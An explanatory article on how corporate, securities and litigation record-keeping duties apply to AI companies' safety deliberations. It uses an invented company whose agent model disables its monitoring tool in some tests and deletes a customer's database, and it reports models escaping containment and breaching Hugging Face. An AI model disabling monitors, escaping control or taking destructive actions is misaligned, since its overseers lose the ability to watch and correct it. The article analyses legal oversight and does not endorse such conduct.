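# Record-keeping and preservation duties for AI companies' internal safety deliberations

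## What is a record-keeping duty, and which AI companies are unlisted?

Companies that build advanced AI models have to decide, often several times a year, whether a model is safe enough to train further or release. Directors discuss the question at board meetings, and executives and researchers argue about it in memos, slide decks and chat threads. Record-keeping duties are the legal requirements that determine whether anyone has to write these discussions down, how long the company has to keep what people wrote, and who can demand to see it. For AI companies, these requirements are spread across corporate law, securities law, the rules of civil litigation, criminal law and a handful of recent laws on frontier AI, meaning the models that take the most computing power to train. Most of the requirements are much older than the AI industry.

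Outsiders tend to ask for such records after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has faced scrutiny of its safety practices since then, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026). Eadicicco and Duffy's *OpenAI files for IPO* (2026) also mentions lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT played a role in shootings and suicides. Investigators of such matters will want to know what managers knew beforehand and what they told each other, and how much they can find out depends heavily on which documents exist.

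### Four separate duties

A company's duty "to keep records" covers four requirements, and an ordinary workplace accident can trigger all of them.

US safety rules require a warehouse operator with more than ten employees to log each serious work injury within seven days of hearing about it. This is a duty to create a record that might not otherwise exist. The operator also has a duty to retain the log for five years after the end of the year it covers, whether or not anyone complains.

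Suppose a conveyor crushes a worker's hand, and the worker's lawyer writes to threaten a suit. From that point at the latest, the operator must stop destroying anything relevant, including the camera footage, the maintenance emails and the texts in which two supervisors discussed the faulty guard. No safety rule required the operator to keep any of these. This duty to preserve covers any material that bears on the dispute, whatever kind of document it is. An internal instruction to suspend deletion is called a legal hold, and losing evidence that the company should have preserved is called spoliation.

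The duty to produce requires whoever holds an existing record to hand it to someone entitled to it. If a government inspector asks for the injury log, the operator has four business hours to supply it. The worker's lawyer can demand the emails once the lawsuit has begun.

Meeting one of these duties is no defence to breaching another. If the operator keeps a flawless log for the full five years, it satisfies the safety rules, but it still breaches the duty to preserve if it lets the camera system overwrite the footage a month after the lawyer's letter. If it saves everything but refuses to hand it over, it breaches the duty to produce records. If it never logged the injury, it has breached the duty to create a record, and an inspector who asks for one will have nothing to collect.

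A company can delete many of its records without breaching any duty. For example, a company that wipes its chat messages every thirty days is generally acting lawfully if no rule requires it to keep those messages and nobody has reason to expect a dispute or an investigation. This is a problem for AI safety because staff do so much of their arguing in chat.

The duties to preserve and produce records do not cover unrecorded conversations. If two directors talk in a corridor, the company does not generally have to write up the conversation afterward. A court can question the directors, but they would be answering from memory. A company may also have to preserve a document that it never has to produce. Privilege protects confidential legal advice, so a company can keep a lawyer's memo under a legal hold for years without the other side reading it.

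### The legal form of the company

The duty to preserve records applies to almost anyone who expects a lawsuit, including private individuals, so a company's legal form makes little difference to it. Legal form matters much more for the duty to make minutes (the approved written account of a board meeting) and for who may inspect them.

Most of the American companies at issue are Delaware corporations. Stockholders elect a board of directors to oversee the business, and courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes between stockholders and the board, even if every employee works in California. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a variant of the ordinary form. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic explains that Delaware law expressly permits directors of these corporations to balance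 stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written into the certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

A director of a public benefit corporation therefore has a stronger basis for voting to delay a profitable model for safety reasons. Record-keeping duties change only slightly. At least every two years, a public benefit corporation must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its purpose, a record that an ordinary corporation has no duty to create. Otherwise it makes and keeps minutes under the same rules as any other Delaware corporation.

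According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic's main innovation was to supplement the public benefit form with a trust that holds a special class of shares with the power to elect directors. The trustees may well discuss safety among themselves, but their notes would not be minutes of Anthropic's board.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, that nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the Delaware public benefit corporation that runs the business, and it appoints the corporation's directors. The Foundation has no stockholders, and state attorneys general supervise it as a charity. One of its committees reviews safety and can require the company to hold back a release. The two boards share members, so when those members discuss a risky model, it may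 be unclear which board is meeting.

In the United Kingdom, the usual form is the private limited company, which may not offer its shares to the public. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, grew out of a London private limited company that Google bought in 2014. It is also a subsidiary in a listed group, since Google's parent, Alphabet, trades on Nasdaq. A subsidiary is a separate legal person with its own directors and records, even if its parent owns every share. Decisions about a model may be made several levels above the company whose minutes a British court would examine first. They may also be made in a company with no board, since Delaware lets the owners of a limited liability company, such as Google, run it without directors.

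### Who is listed in December 2026

OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab are unlisted, which means their shares do not trade on any public exchange. Anthropic was also unlisted until very recently.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at an offer price that valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Listing makes Anthropic a reporting company, which must file regular reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). But Anthropic was unlisted when its board took every safety decision between the company's founding in 2021 and that November, including the launch of the first Claude model in 2023. The records it had to make and keep of those decisions therefore depend on the duties that applied to unlisted companies at the time.

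OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026 but has not sold shares to the public. It said then that a listing might be some way off because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (quoted in Eadicicco and Duffy). Its most recent funding round had valued it at $852 billion. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", as Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. Executives are now looking at 2027 while they work on safety concerns and wait out an uncertain economy, according to Mint. The company's president, Greg Brockman, has told staff to prepare for the "increasing scrutiny" that public companies face. OpenAI is currently the most prominent unlisted company whose safety decisions affect a very large number of people.

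xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded to build the Grok models, has moved the other way, into a listed group. Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired it in February 2026 and listed on Nasdaq on 12 June. The AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. In October Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence"; Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, covered the change. It is no sideline. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Rockets Past Estimates and Fuels AI Hype*, the AI segment brought in $7.56 billion of the group's $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter. A segment is only a category in the accounts, though. It has no directors, so the revenue figures leave open which legal entity's board, if any, deliberates about Grok.

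SpaceX complicates any simple contrast between listed and unlisted companies. It is a Texas corporation, so Delaware law does not govern relations between its directors and its stockholders. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that companies file with the SEC before selling shares to the public, told investors that Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the offering. That share would let him decide who sits on the board even though the company is listed. The filing also said that SpaceX, as a "controlled company", intended to rely on exemptions from some of Nasdaq's governance requirements.

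Google DeepMind is a similar case. Its London company is technically unlisted, since Alphabet owns it and its shares aren't traded. But Alphabet is a reporting company and answers to public stockholders for the whole group. It seems more useful to treat DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business as parts of listed groups, though the subsidiaries in those groups keep separate records.

The remaining two are venture-funded start-ups. Ilya Sutskever, who sent fellow OpenAI directors a memo by disappearing email in 2023, later co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The company had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Nvidia took a substantial stake in July, although the company had no product (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief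 Mira Murati, has been negotiating a private round of at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*.

### A board meeting that leaves five records

Larkfield Inc. is an invented company that illustrates how the duties apply to one discussion. It is an ordinary Delaware corporation with offices in San Francisco. Venture funds and employees own its shares, which are not listed on any exchange. Its newest model took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and the company's revenue last year was $700 million.

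Larkfield's board meets by video call in March to decide whether to release an AI model. Customers would use the model as an agent, meaning software that carries out long tasks on its own. In tests, it sometimes switched off the tool Larkfield uses to monitor it. Nobody has sued Larkfield over the model, and no regulator has asked about it. One customer in the early trial has emailed to complain that the agent deleted part of its database, but the email didn't mention a lawyer. After ninety minutes, the board votes five to two to release the model the following week.

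The debate leaves five records.

1. *The minutes.* Larkfield's general counsel, its senior in-house lawyer, acts as secretary to the board and drafts two pages the next day. She writes that management presented the test results, that the directors asked questions and discussed them, and that the motion passed by five votes to two. She leaves out who argued what. The board will approve the minutes at its next meeting, six weeks later.
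2. *The slide deck.* The chief executive's staff posted twenty-two slides to the board portal, a secure website for directors' papers, four days before the meeting. One slide deals with safety, in a traffic-light chart that rates the monitoring problem amber. The final deck stays in the portal. Earlier drafts sit on a shared drive, and in one of them the light is red.
3. *The safety team's memo.* The head of safety testing wrote nine pages to the chief executive and copied in the general counsel. She reported that the model disabled the monitor in 4% of test runs, and she recommended a delay of eight weeks. She typed "privileged and confidential" at the top, though no lawyer had asked for the memo. The directors never received it. It remains in the company's email system.
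4. *The Signal thread.* Three directors and the chief executive message each other on their own phones during the call and that evening, in a Signal group whose messages delete themselves after a week. One director who voted for release writes that she would have voted against it if a competitor were not launching the same month. The chief executive replies that the red version of the slide would have frightened people. Nobody takes a screenshot, and Signal keeps no copy.
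5. *The AI notetaker's transcript.* The chief of staff had set his notetaking software to record every call in his calendar and forgot to switch it off. The software turned the meeting into a word-for-word transcript with speakers' names, plus a one-page summary. It put one director's objection under another director's name. Both files stay on the software vendor's servers until somebody deletes them, and at least two directors do not know that they exist.

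Larkfield releases the model on schedule. Nineteen days after the board meeting, a lawyer for the customer with the damaged database writes to Larkfield, threatening to sue and asking the company to keep all relevant documents. By then the Signal messages have been gone for about twelve days. The minutes are still a draft, and the other three records have not been moved.

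## What must a company write down about its board meetings?

Larkfield's general counsel summarized a ninety-minute argument in two pages, and Delaware law probably required no more of her. Section 142(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires one of a company's officers to keep a book that records "the proceedings of the meetings of the stockholders and directors". According to Jackson and Dockery, two lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, this is the statute's only requirement to keep minutes. The section applies to both listed and unlisted corporations, and it sets no deadline, minimum level of detail or penalty for noncompliance.

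### What the statutes require

A Delaware board can meet by phone or video, as long as everyone taking part can hear each other. Larkfield's call was therefore a meeting, but the Signal thread wasn't, because the people in it were typing. Nobody had to write up the thread, even though it contained the frankest explanation of why one director voted for release.

Boards can also act without meeting if every director consents in writing or by "electronic transmission", which the Delaware Code defines as a communication that creates a record the recipient can keep, retrieve, review and print. The company must then file the consents with its minutes. Suppose Larkfield's directors had all approved the release in a Signal group instead of on a call, with messages set to delete after a week. It is unclear whether these messages would fit the definition, since recipients could save them in time. But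 if nobody did, Larkfield would have no consents to file. Directors should therefore make formal decisions elsewhere, though the minutes rule doesn't stop them from arguing on Signal.

Section 142(a) mentions meetings of stockholders and directors but not of board committees, so it does not expressly require committees to keep minutes. This matters because a board may leave most of its safety work to a committee. The rule on written consents refers to the minutes of a committee's proceedings, so the drafters seem to have assumed that committees keep them.

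Delaware also sets no period for keeping minutes. Section 224 lets a company store its minute book on any device or database, provided that it can produce a legible paper copy within a reasonable time. A company that destroyed its minutes after five years would look odd and would lose its best evidence of what the board had approved, but neither the company nor its critics could point to a date on which the duty to keep them ended.

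California's wording is a little broader. Section 1500, reproduced in Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 1500*, requires a corporation to keep "minutes of the proceedings of its shareholders, board and committees of the board". Larkfield has its offices in San Francisco, but "corporation" in the California code generally means a company formed under California law. Section 2115 purports to extend section 1500 to out-of-state companies that do most of their business in California and have mostly Californian stockholders, but exempts companies listed on the major exchanges. In 2005, in a dispute over voting on a merger, Delaware's Supreme Court refused to let section 2115 override Delaware law. An unlisted Delaware company would probably argue that Delaware law governs its minutes too.

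California doesn't define "minutes" either. *Do Corporate Minutes Include Chat Messages*, a blog post from the law firm Allen Matkins, describes a 2023 appeal, *Han v. Korean American Federation of Los Angeles*, in which a member of a nonprofit argued that her right to inspect minutes covered a committee's chat-room records. The court disagreed because she had not shown that the committee used the chat room for its "proceedings" rather than for informal conversation. Her only evidence was a page announcing the time and date of a meeting. The decision is unpublished, so it carries little weight as precedent. It also leaves open how a court would treat a committee that debated and settled a safety question in a chat channel, though that committee would have a much weaker claim that the channel was informal.

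The British rule is stricter. Under section 248 of the *Companies Act 2006*, every company must record "minutes of all proceedings at meetings of its directors" and keep them for at least ten years from the date of the meeting. If a company fails to do so, every officer in default commits an offence. The maximum fine is currently £1,000, plus up to £100 for each day the breach continues. According to the official notes, the Act introduced the ten-year period and moved liability from the company to its officers. A criminal conviction may matter to an executive at an AI company, even though the fine is trivial.

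"Every company" includes private companies, so section 248 applies to Google DeepMind's London company. But it covers only meetings of that company's directors. If Google executives in California decide to release a Gemini model, section 248 doesn't require anyone to take minutes of their conversation.

The UK's model articles are a standard constitution that applies to a private company unless it adopts something different. Article 15 extends the ten-year duty to decisions that the board takes without a meeting, as LegalVision's *What Do Board Minutes Cover in England and Wales?* explains. Directors who agree by text message to release a model would have to record the decision, but not the messages that led up to it.

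None of these provisions requires the minutes to give the reasons for a decision or to name the directors who voted against it. Under Delaware's section 174, a director can avoid personal liability for an unlawful dividend by having her dissent entered in the minute book. There is no equivalent for a vote on releasing an AI model. The two Larkfield directors who voted no can ask the general counsel to name them in the minutes, but section 142(a) doesn't require her to do so.

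### Nonprofits and public benefit corporations

The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation, so section 142(a) covers its board too. As a charity, it must also file a public federal tax return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Two of the governance questions in Part VI of the form concern records.

On line 8, the organisation must state whether it documented, at the time, every meeting and written action of its board and of any committee with authority to act for the board. The IRS accepts approved minutes, emails or similar writings that show what the board or committee did, when it acted and who made the decision. A record counts as made at the time if it is finished by the next meeting or within 60 days of the event, whichever is later. An organisation that answers "no" must explain its practice on a separate schedule. On line 14, the organisation must state whether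 it has a written policy on retaining and destroying documents.

These questions don't create a duty to keep minutes or adopt a policy. The form describes the policies as not required by the tax code, and the instructions add that the right practice depends on an organisation's size, type and culture. Organisations still face some pressure to answer "yes". The IRS uses the answers to assess the risk that an organisation is breaking tax law, according to its *Form 990, Part VI*. ASAE's guide for associations, *Basic Form 990 Governance Policies and Procedures* (2024), warns that a "no" could attract IRS scrutiny and look bad to members and donors. A false "yes" is riskier, since an officer signs the return under penalty of perjury.

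The Foundation answered "yes" to all of these questions for 2024 in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, which lists Altman as the signing officer. The return also mentions the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which dates from May 2024. If that committee had authority to act for the board, the "yes" covers its meetings too. The return doesn't include any minutes, and its "yes" on document destruction doesn't show whether the policy covers chat messages or how soon staff may delete them.

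The form calls for more detailed records of pay decisions than of any other board decision. On line 15, the organisation must report whether it documented the deliberation as well as the decision on the chief executive's compensation. If the board decided to release a model, a note of the outcome would be enough to answer line 8.

Anthropic has no such return to file, as Willison (2026) pointed out, because a public benefit corporation is not a nonprofit. What it owes instead is the periodic statement to stockholders. Section 366 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires the statement to cover the company's promotion of its stated public benefit and of the interests of people its conduct materially affects. It has to contain:

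- the objectives that the board has set for promoting them;
- the standards that the board has adopted to measure progress;
- objective factual information, based on those standards, about whether the company is meeting the objectives;
- an assessment of its success.

The statement required by section 366 is a more substantial duty than taking minutes. A board whose stated benefit is the responsible development of AI has to choose its own standards for measuring responsibility and report against them. But the company writes the statement at least every two years rather than after each decision, and the statement doesn't have to mention any particular model. It goes to stockholders, and the company has to publish it only if its certificate of incorporation or bylaws require that.

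### How minutes get written

The corporate secretary or a lawyer usually takes notes during the meeting and turns them into a draft. The chair and senior managers comment on it, and the board approves a final version at its next meeting. Short-form minutes list who attended, what the board resolved and how the vote went. Long-form minutes are still much less detailed than a transcript, but they add the papers the directors received, the topics they discussed and the advisers who spoke.

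Lawyers deliberately leave details out of board minutes. Guidance from the Association of Corporate Counsel recommends writing minutes on the assumption that third parties will scrutinise them, and emphasising actions over the substance of discussion. For major decisions, it recommends more detail about the process and general topics, but not about specific points, because opponents could misread them. Larkfield's release was a major decision, so minutes in this style might record that the board reviewed the monitoring tests, considered the risk to customers and discussed a delay, but would leave out why two directors voted against release.

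Companies have reason to write more, because minutes are often the directors' main evidence that they took a risk seriously. Under section 249 of the UK Act, minutes authenticated by the chair are evidence of what happened at the meeting. SHMA's *The importance of accurate minute writing* cites a governance institute's advice to keep minutes for the life of the organisation, beyond the ten-year minimum.

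When a lawyer advises the board during a meeting, the minutes typically record that counsel gave advice on a named subject and put any detail in a separate passage. The company can then black out that passage if it later has to hand over the rest. According to the law firm Skadden, Delaware law also treats lawyers' drafts of minutes as privileged.

Companies differ in what they do with notes and drafts after the board approves the minutes. Jackson and Dockery describe practices ranging from collecting every note to destroying everything except the final record. Larkfield no longer has that choice, because the customer's lawyer wrote before the board had approved the minutes. The general counsel now has to keep her notes and first draft, and she has to finish the minutes knowing that the customer is threatening to sue over the decision they record. Comparing the first draft with the approved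 minutes will show any changes in wording.

### What AI notetakers change

Until recently, a company that discarded its notes had one account of each meeting. *The Documentation Paradox*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the bank lawyer Patrick Meson, observes that an AI notetaker can produce a recording, a transcript, a summary, an action list, a history of prompts and several drafts from the same call. The tool can create these records without anyone deciding to make them, as happened at Larkfield.

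No statute discussed above requires a company to record or transcribe its meetings. But once a transcript exists, the duties to preserve and produce documents apply to it as to any other. The law firm Goodwin's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026) warns in particular about keeping a transcript, or very detailed AI-written "super minutes", alongside the approved minutes. If the two differ, an opponent can argue that the company sanitised the minutes. Larkfield's transcript would be very useful to a customer's lawyer because it shows who objected and in what words.

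It would also mislead her in one place, because the software attributed a director's objection to someone else. Goodwin lists misattribution and invented content among the known faults of these tools. Skadden adds that a transcript doesn't convey the inflections that mark a joke or sarcasm. A recording would settle a dispute over who was speaking, but Larkfield has only the text and a summary.

The files are harder to control because the vendor holds them. Goodwin cites a copyright case in which a federal court ordered an AI provider to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The order excluded customers on enterprise contracts. If a company's staff use a consumer tool, material the company thought was gone may therefore still exist. Larkfield also has a consent problem, because California generally requires everyone's consent to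 record a confidential conversation, and at least two directors didn't know the software was running.

The 2026 guidance mostly advises boards to create fewer records. Goodwin recommends treating the approved minutes as the only official record and keeping no verbatim transcript. It also recommends deleting AI material on a fixed schedule that stops automatically when a legal hold begins. Meson proposes turning AI notetakers off by default in board and legal meetings. For routine meetings, he offers an alternative in which a named person checks the AI's version and formally adopts it as the record, and the raw material is later deleted. That would remove the second, conflicting account. Section 224 of Delaware's corporate law is flexible about the form of records and doesn't appear to prohibit this. None of these lawyers recommends keeping the transcript for a future investigator, which isn't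 surprising, since they are advising companies on how to limit their exposure.

### Are AI transcripts privileged?

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared in anticipation of litigation. Two federal rulings from February 2026 reached opposite results on whether these protections covered material made with AI tools, partly because the cases involved very different people.

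In *United States v. Heppner*, a New York case, an executive facing criminal charges had used a publicly available AI tool without direction from his lawyers. The court held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work product protection covered the resulting documents. Privilege did not apply because the tool was not an attorney and the platform's terms disclosed that it could share user data with third parties. Work product protection did not apply because counsel had neither prepared the documents nor directed their preparation.

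In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman representing herself in a civil suit in Michigan had used ChatGPT to help prepare her case. The court held that her queries and the outputs were work product reflecting her own thinking. Using ChatGPT did not waive the protection, because waiver generally requires disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. Meson notes that a Colorado court took a similar view of waiver in *Morgan v. V2X*.

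Much of the conflict arises because attorney-client privilege and work product protection are lost in different ways. Showing a confidential legal discussion to any outsider can destroy the privilege, while work product usually stays protected unless it reaches the other side. The courts still seem to differ on whether material that someone creates with an AI tool, without a lawyer's direction, can be work product. *Warner* is of limited help to a company because the plaintiff there was in effect her own lawyer.

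Neither case concerned a board meeting. Most of Larkfield's transcript would have no protection under either ruling, because the directors were making a business decision when no lawsuit was expected. If the general counsel gave legal advice during the meeting, the company would want to withhold that passage, but an opponent could cite *Heppner* to argue that the company gave up the privilege by letting the vendor's software listen. An enterprise contract with strict confidentiality terms should help Larkfield rebut that argument, but Skadden cautions that a vendor's promise of confidentiality doesn't make an exchange with an AI tool privileged. According to Meson, the American Bar Association now says lawyers should switch notetakers off in privileged meetings.

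Directors' use of chatbots raises the same issue. Skadden describes a 2026 Delaware case in which a chief executive had asked a chatbot to help plan how to avoid a payment of up to $250 million. The court quoted the conversations as evidence of his motive and noted that some of the logs had been deleted. If a Larkfield director had pasted the slide deck into a chatbot the night before the vote and asked whether amber was good enough, that conversation would have been a sixth record.

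## Must directors be able to show that they discussed safety?

Delaware's rule on minutes doesn't require Larkfield's directors to show that they considered safety, but they still have reason to want a record. If the release damaged the company badly enough, a stockholder could sue them personally for failing to oversee the risk. Judges in such suits have treated gaps in the minutes as evidence that the board never discussed the subject.

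### How an oversight claim works

Lawyers call this suit an oversight claim, or a Caremark claim, after the 1996 Delaware case that established it. The stockholder sues on the company's behalf because the company suffered the loss, and any damages go to the company. The customer whose database Larkfield's agent damaged could sue Larkfield for its own losses but couldn't bring an oversight claim.

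In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court described two versions of the claim. In a no-system claim, the directors "utterly failed" to set up any way for news of a risk to reach the board. In an ignored-warnings claim, a reporting system existed, but the directors consciously failed to monitor it or act on its warnings, which lawyers call red flags.

Both versions require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. Gross negligence isn't enough, even though Delaware corporate law treats it as something close to recklessness. This requirement makes the claim very hard to win, but directors who lose may have to pay damages. Many Delaware companies have a clause in their certificate of incorporation that spares directors from paying damages for carelessness, and the law doesn't let that clause cover bad faith.

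Most of these suits are dismissed at the first stage. The decision to sue normally belongs to the board, so a stockholder who wants to bypass it must allege specific facts showing that most of the directors couldn't judge the claim impartially, usually because they would probably be liable themselves. The stockholder can't yet question anyone under oath, so these facts come largely from minutes and board papers that the company has handed over on request.

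Officers have a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility, as the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, held in a 2023 case about McDonald's. Larkfield's chief executive, unlike its directors, received the safety team's memo, so a stockholder might well sue him too. But if most of the directors are unlikely to be liable, the board keeps control of any claim against him.

Directors owe these duties to the corporation itself, whoever owns its shares, so the duties apply whether or not the company is listed on a stock exchange. The leading modern case concerns an unlisted company.

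### What was missing at Blue Bell and Boeing

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, was privately held, as Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* points out. In early 2015 its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, shut every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce.

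Jack Marchand, a stockholder, obtained board records and sued. According to VanHofwegen's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case summary for law students, managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak. Marchand found no reference to them in that year's board minutes. The board also had no food safety committee and no schedule for hearing about food safety.

The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit. Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards* explains that the judge thought Marchand was really complaining that Blue Bell's controls had worked badly, not that it had none. In June 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Blue Bell's compliance with food regulations didn't help the directors, because it "does not imply that the board implemented a system" of its own, the court wrote in a passage quoted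 in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). Managers had briefed the board regularly on operations, but they decided for themselves whether to mention food safety. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the court thought the oversight duty "would be a chimera" if such an arrangement were enough for a risk that was "essential and mission critical".

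The court was deciding only whether the suit could continue, so it accepted Marchand's allegations as true. The directors could still offer their own evidence at trial, which began in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) describes it as the first trial of an oversight claim. Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026) reports that the former chief executive, Paul Kruse, testified that monthly board meetings had produced detailed minutes and that managers were free to walk into his office with concerns. An open-door policy leaves no record and depends on managers choosing to use it. When the trial ended in March, Bloomberg Law still called a win for the directors "highly probable". The missing entries were enough to get the case to trial, but the plaintiff must prove bad faith to win.

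Boeing's records were far more extensive, but the gaps in them hurt its directors' defense just as much. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Stockholders obtained more than 44,100 documents, totaling over 630,000 pages, before they filed their complaint. Judge Morgan Zurn (2021) found in *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* that it was reasonable to infer that if information clearing the directors wasn't in those documents, it didn't exist.

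No committee of Boeing's board had responsibility for airplane safety. The audit committee, which handled risk in general, never mentioned "safety" in connection with the 737 MAX between the plane's development and its grounding. When the board approved the plane in August 2011, the minutes covered market share and competition with Airbus. Three people at the meeting said no director asked how the larger engines would affect safety. Boeing had an internal safety review board, but it had no way to report to the directors.

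Boeing's lawyers pointed to documents that mentioned "safety", but Zurn found no substantive discussion of airplane safety in them. Some concerned a programme to reduce workplace injuries, and another listed safety alongside quality, productivity and cost as a benefit of an engineering method.

Some of the records that did exist also hurt the directors. According to JD Supra, the minutes showed the board treating the first crash as a public relations and litigation problem. Directors later emailed each other to suggest a first meeting devoted to airplane safety, and Zurn took those emails as a sign that they knew they had fallen short. She let both a no-system claim and an ignored-warnings claim go ahead. The case settled for $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety.

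### A board that discussed safety at every meeting

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet because workers had removed four bolts and never replaced them. Stockholders sued the directors again. Zurn had since joined Delaware's Supreme Court but sat in her old court to hear the case, which Skadden (2026) considers significant. She dismissed the suit in August (*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, Zurn 2026).

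By then the board had discussed airplane safety at every meeting. The new committee had met at least twenty-three times in two and a half years and received several standing reports on matters such as recent incidents and open risks. The plaintiffs spent ninety-five pages describing what the directors had read in such reports and argued that nearly all of it amounted to red flags. Zurn thought that this theory risked turning thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. She found that the reports contained at most "yellow flags" about general operational risks, many of which had nothing to do with the missing bolts.

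The directors didn't have to show that the reports had led to successful fixes. Boeing workers had been wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete. A 2023 report told directors that the problem had held steady since 2021 and that efforts to fix it had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn saw no bad faith, because management was still analysing the causes and retraining staff.

The two Boeing rulings can't show how much the improved records mattered on their own, because the directors had also changed what they did. They do show what kind of record helps: the company could produce named reports that reached a named committee on a regular schedule, with a note of what management was doing about each problem.

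### Is model safety "mission critical"?

Delaware judges expect the most of boards when a risk is mission critical, but they have given no clear test for which risks qualify. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, infers from the cases that one likely example is a legal requirement at the core of a company's only line of business, where a breach could stop the company from doing business. Food safety at an ice cream maker clearly fits. Model safety at a company that sells only AI models seems similarly important, but much less law governs it.

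Several lawyers think the doctrine will reach AI. Bafus, Bell and Grasso (2026), in *AI in the Boardroom*, call AI governance "a natural next step" after cybersecurity, particularly where AI is core to the business. A June 2026 guest post on The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability, argues that the duty grows with the importance of the risk, and that for a critical risk the board can't rely only on what management chooses to report. Larkfield would do badly by that standard if its board heard about the monitoring problem only because the chief executive's staff gave it one slide.

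Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) makes the most detailed case. It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes the code or training procedures that produce its successors, with little human review. The post argues that the safety of such systems is a "plausible candidate" for mission-critical treatment. It also argues that a company can undermine its board's oversight through technical choices, such as switching off tamper-proof logs to improve performance, which would leave managers with nothing to audit or report. If a court agreed, the oversight duty would give boards a reason to care about engineering logs as well as minutes.

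The same post concedes that no court has yet held that AI safety is mission critical. Blue Bell's case involved immediate physical danger and an established regulator, and Delaware courts haven't automatically extended its reasoning to software. The cybersecurity cases also offer less support than they appear to. In a 2021 ruling about a data breach at the Marriott hotel group, quoted by Bafus and colleagues, the judge wrote that corporate governance "must evolve" as cyber risks become clear, but dismissed the claim.

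A court might be more receptive to a case about a death linked to a chatbot than to one about a data breach, because the harm would be physical, as it was at Blue Bell and Boeing. A court would probably accept model safety as mission critical for a company such as OpenAI. The plaintiff would still have to show that the directors acted in bad faith.

### Business risk and breaches of law

Delaware courts rarely hold directors liable when a company takes a terrible risk without breaking any law. In the classic ruling, from 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a suit over Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages. The stockholders argued that the directors had ignored warnings about the housing market. The court held that overseeing business risk is "fundamentally different" from overseeing compliance with the law, because judges would otherwise be evaluating business decisions in hindsight.

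Later cases have taken the same approach. An oversight suit failed against the directors of SolarWinds, whose software hackers used to get into thousands of organisations in 2020. The judge noted that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case in which one might. In a 2026 case about the financial firm B. Riley, the alleged warnings included debt downgrades and falling projections. According to LexBlog, these weren't signs of illegality, and the court required directors to have actually known of evidence of lawbreaking.

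This is a serious obstacle for a claim about releasing an AI model. Racing a competitor is a business decision, however bad the Larkfield director's Signal message about a competitor's launch looks. The Boeing stockholders argued similarly in 2026 that the board had kept production targets it knew Boeing couldn't meet safely and legally. Zurn replied that production targets are business decisions, which courts presume directors make in good faith.

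California's law on frontier AI may weaken the obstacle. Larkfield is large enough that the law requires it to publish a safety framework and follow it. Suppose Larkfield promises in its framework not to release a model that can disable its monitoring tool until engineers have fixed the problem. Releasing the model in March would then break a legal duty, and directors who knew this and went ahead would be much more exposed to liability. If Larkfield promises only to "consider" such problems, the law adds little to the claim. Because companies write their own frameworks, they have some control over their directors' oversight risk and a reason to write vaguely.

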